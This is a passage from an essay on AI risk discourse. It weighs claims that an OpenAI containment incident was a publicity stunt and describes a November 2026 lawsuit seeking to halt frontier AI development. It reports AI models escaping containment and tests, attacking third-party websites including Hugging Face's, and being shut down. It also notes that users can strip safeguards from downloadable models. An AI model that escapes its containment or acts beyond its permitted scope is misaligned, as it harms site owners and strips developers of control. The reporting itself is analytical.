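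Hutchins was criticising how OpenAI described the accident, not claiming that the company had staged it. Platformer called the idea of a stunt ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its own models and the police had become involved. Hugging Face, the victim, had also disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, whereas a company staging a publicity stunt would usually announce it itself. A stunt looked even less likely in September, when OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models, as Marcus (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments and universities.

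A company can still benefit from an accident it didn't plan. In a podcast published the weekend after the news broke, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, about this. Jackson said that the models had been trying to complete a task people had given them and hadn't set their own goals, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. The incident was good evidence that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its models, but weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive. Altman's remark probably made it easier for sceptics to dismiss the incident as evidence of either.

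Contrary to what the distraction theory would predict, the rest of the industry didn't respond by dwelling on the end of the world. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, and that many of the same companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. Such models especially worry safety advocates, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Other AI executives demanded that OpenAI disclose more. OpenAI promised a technical report, and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026).

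Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw the incident as a stunt, but the reports show that the view was common enough for journalists to respond to it.

### Company leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing more advanced models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices. In the complaint they allege five unlawful practices, including developing AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

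Much of the case consists of statements by company leaders. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. News reports on the lawsuit add that Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

Altman went on to say in the same sentence that there would be great companies in the meantime. For people who think extinction talk is marketing, the sentence is a strong example because it is both a warning and a pitch to investors. The plaintiffs use it as an admission that the companies knew their products were dangerous. They don't have to believe that Altman was sincere or right about when AGI would come, since none of these quotations includes a date.

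The complaint also cites AI systems that have already escaped tests and attacked websites. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as groups focused on holding technology companies to account. These groups put present harms and existential risk in one complaint, although the distraction argument treats the two as competing for attention. A hacked website is evidence of both, because it harms the owner now and suggests that the developer might lose control of a more powerful system later.

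One detail in the lawsuit supports the view that resources are limited. The nonprofits say they had to divert money and staff from other planned work to deal with the harms that advanced AI threatens (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They have a legal reason to say so, because it helps show that the companies injured them. But a survey about people's worries can't detect this kind of cost.

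The companies now face legal trouble for slowing down as well as for speeding up. In September, a separate lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That month Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. No company made such a pause in 2023. This one followed a summer of accidents and Florida's request to the court, so there is little reason to credit AGI forecasts for it.

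No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case by mid-November. If these quotations help the plaintiffs win, company lawyers will advise executives to stop warning about AI in public, even when their warnings are sincere.
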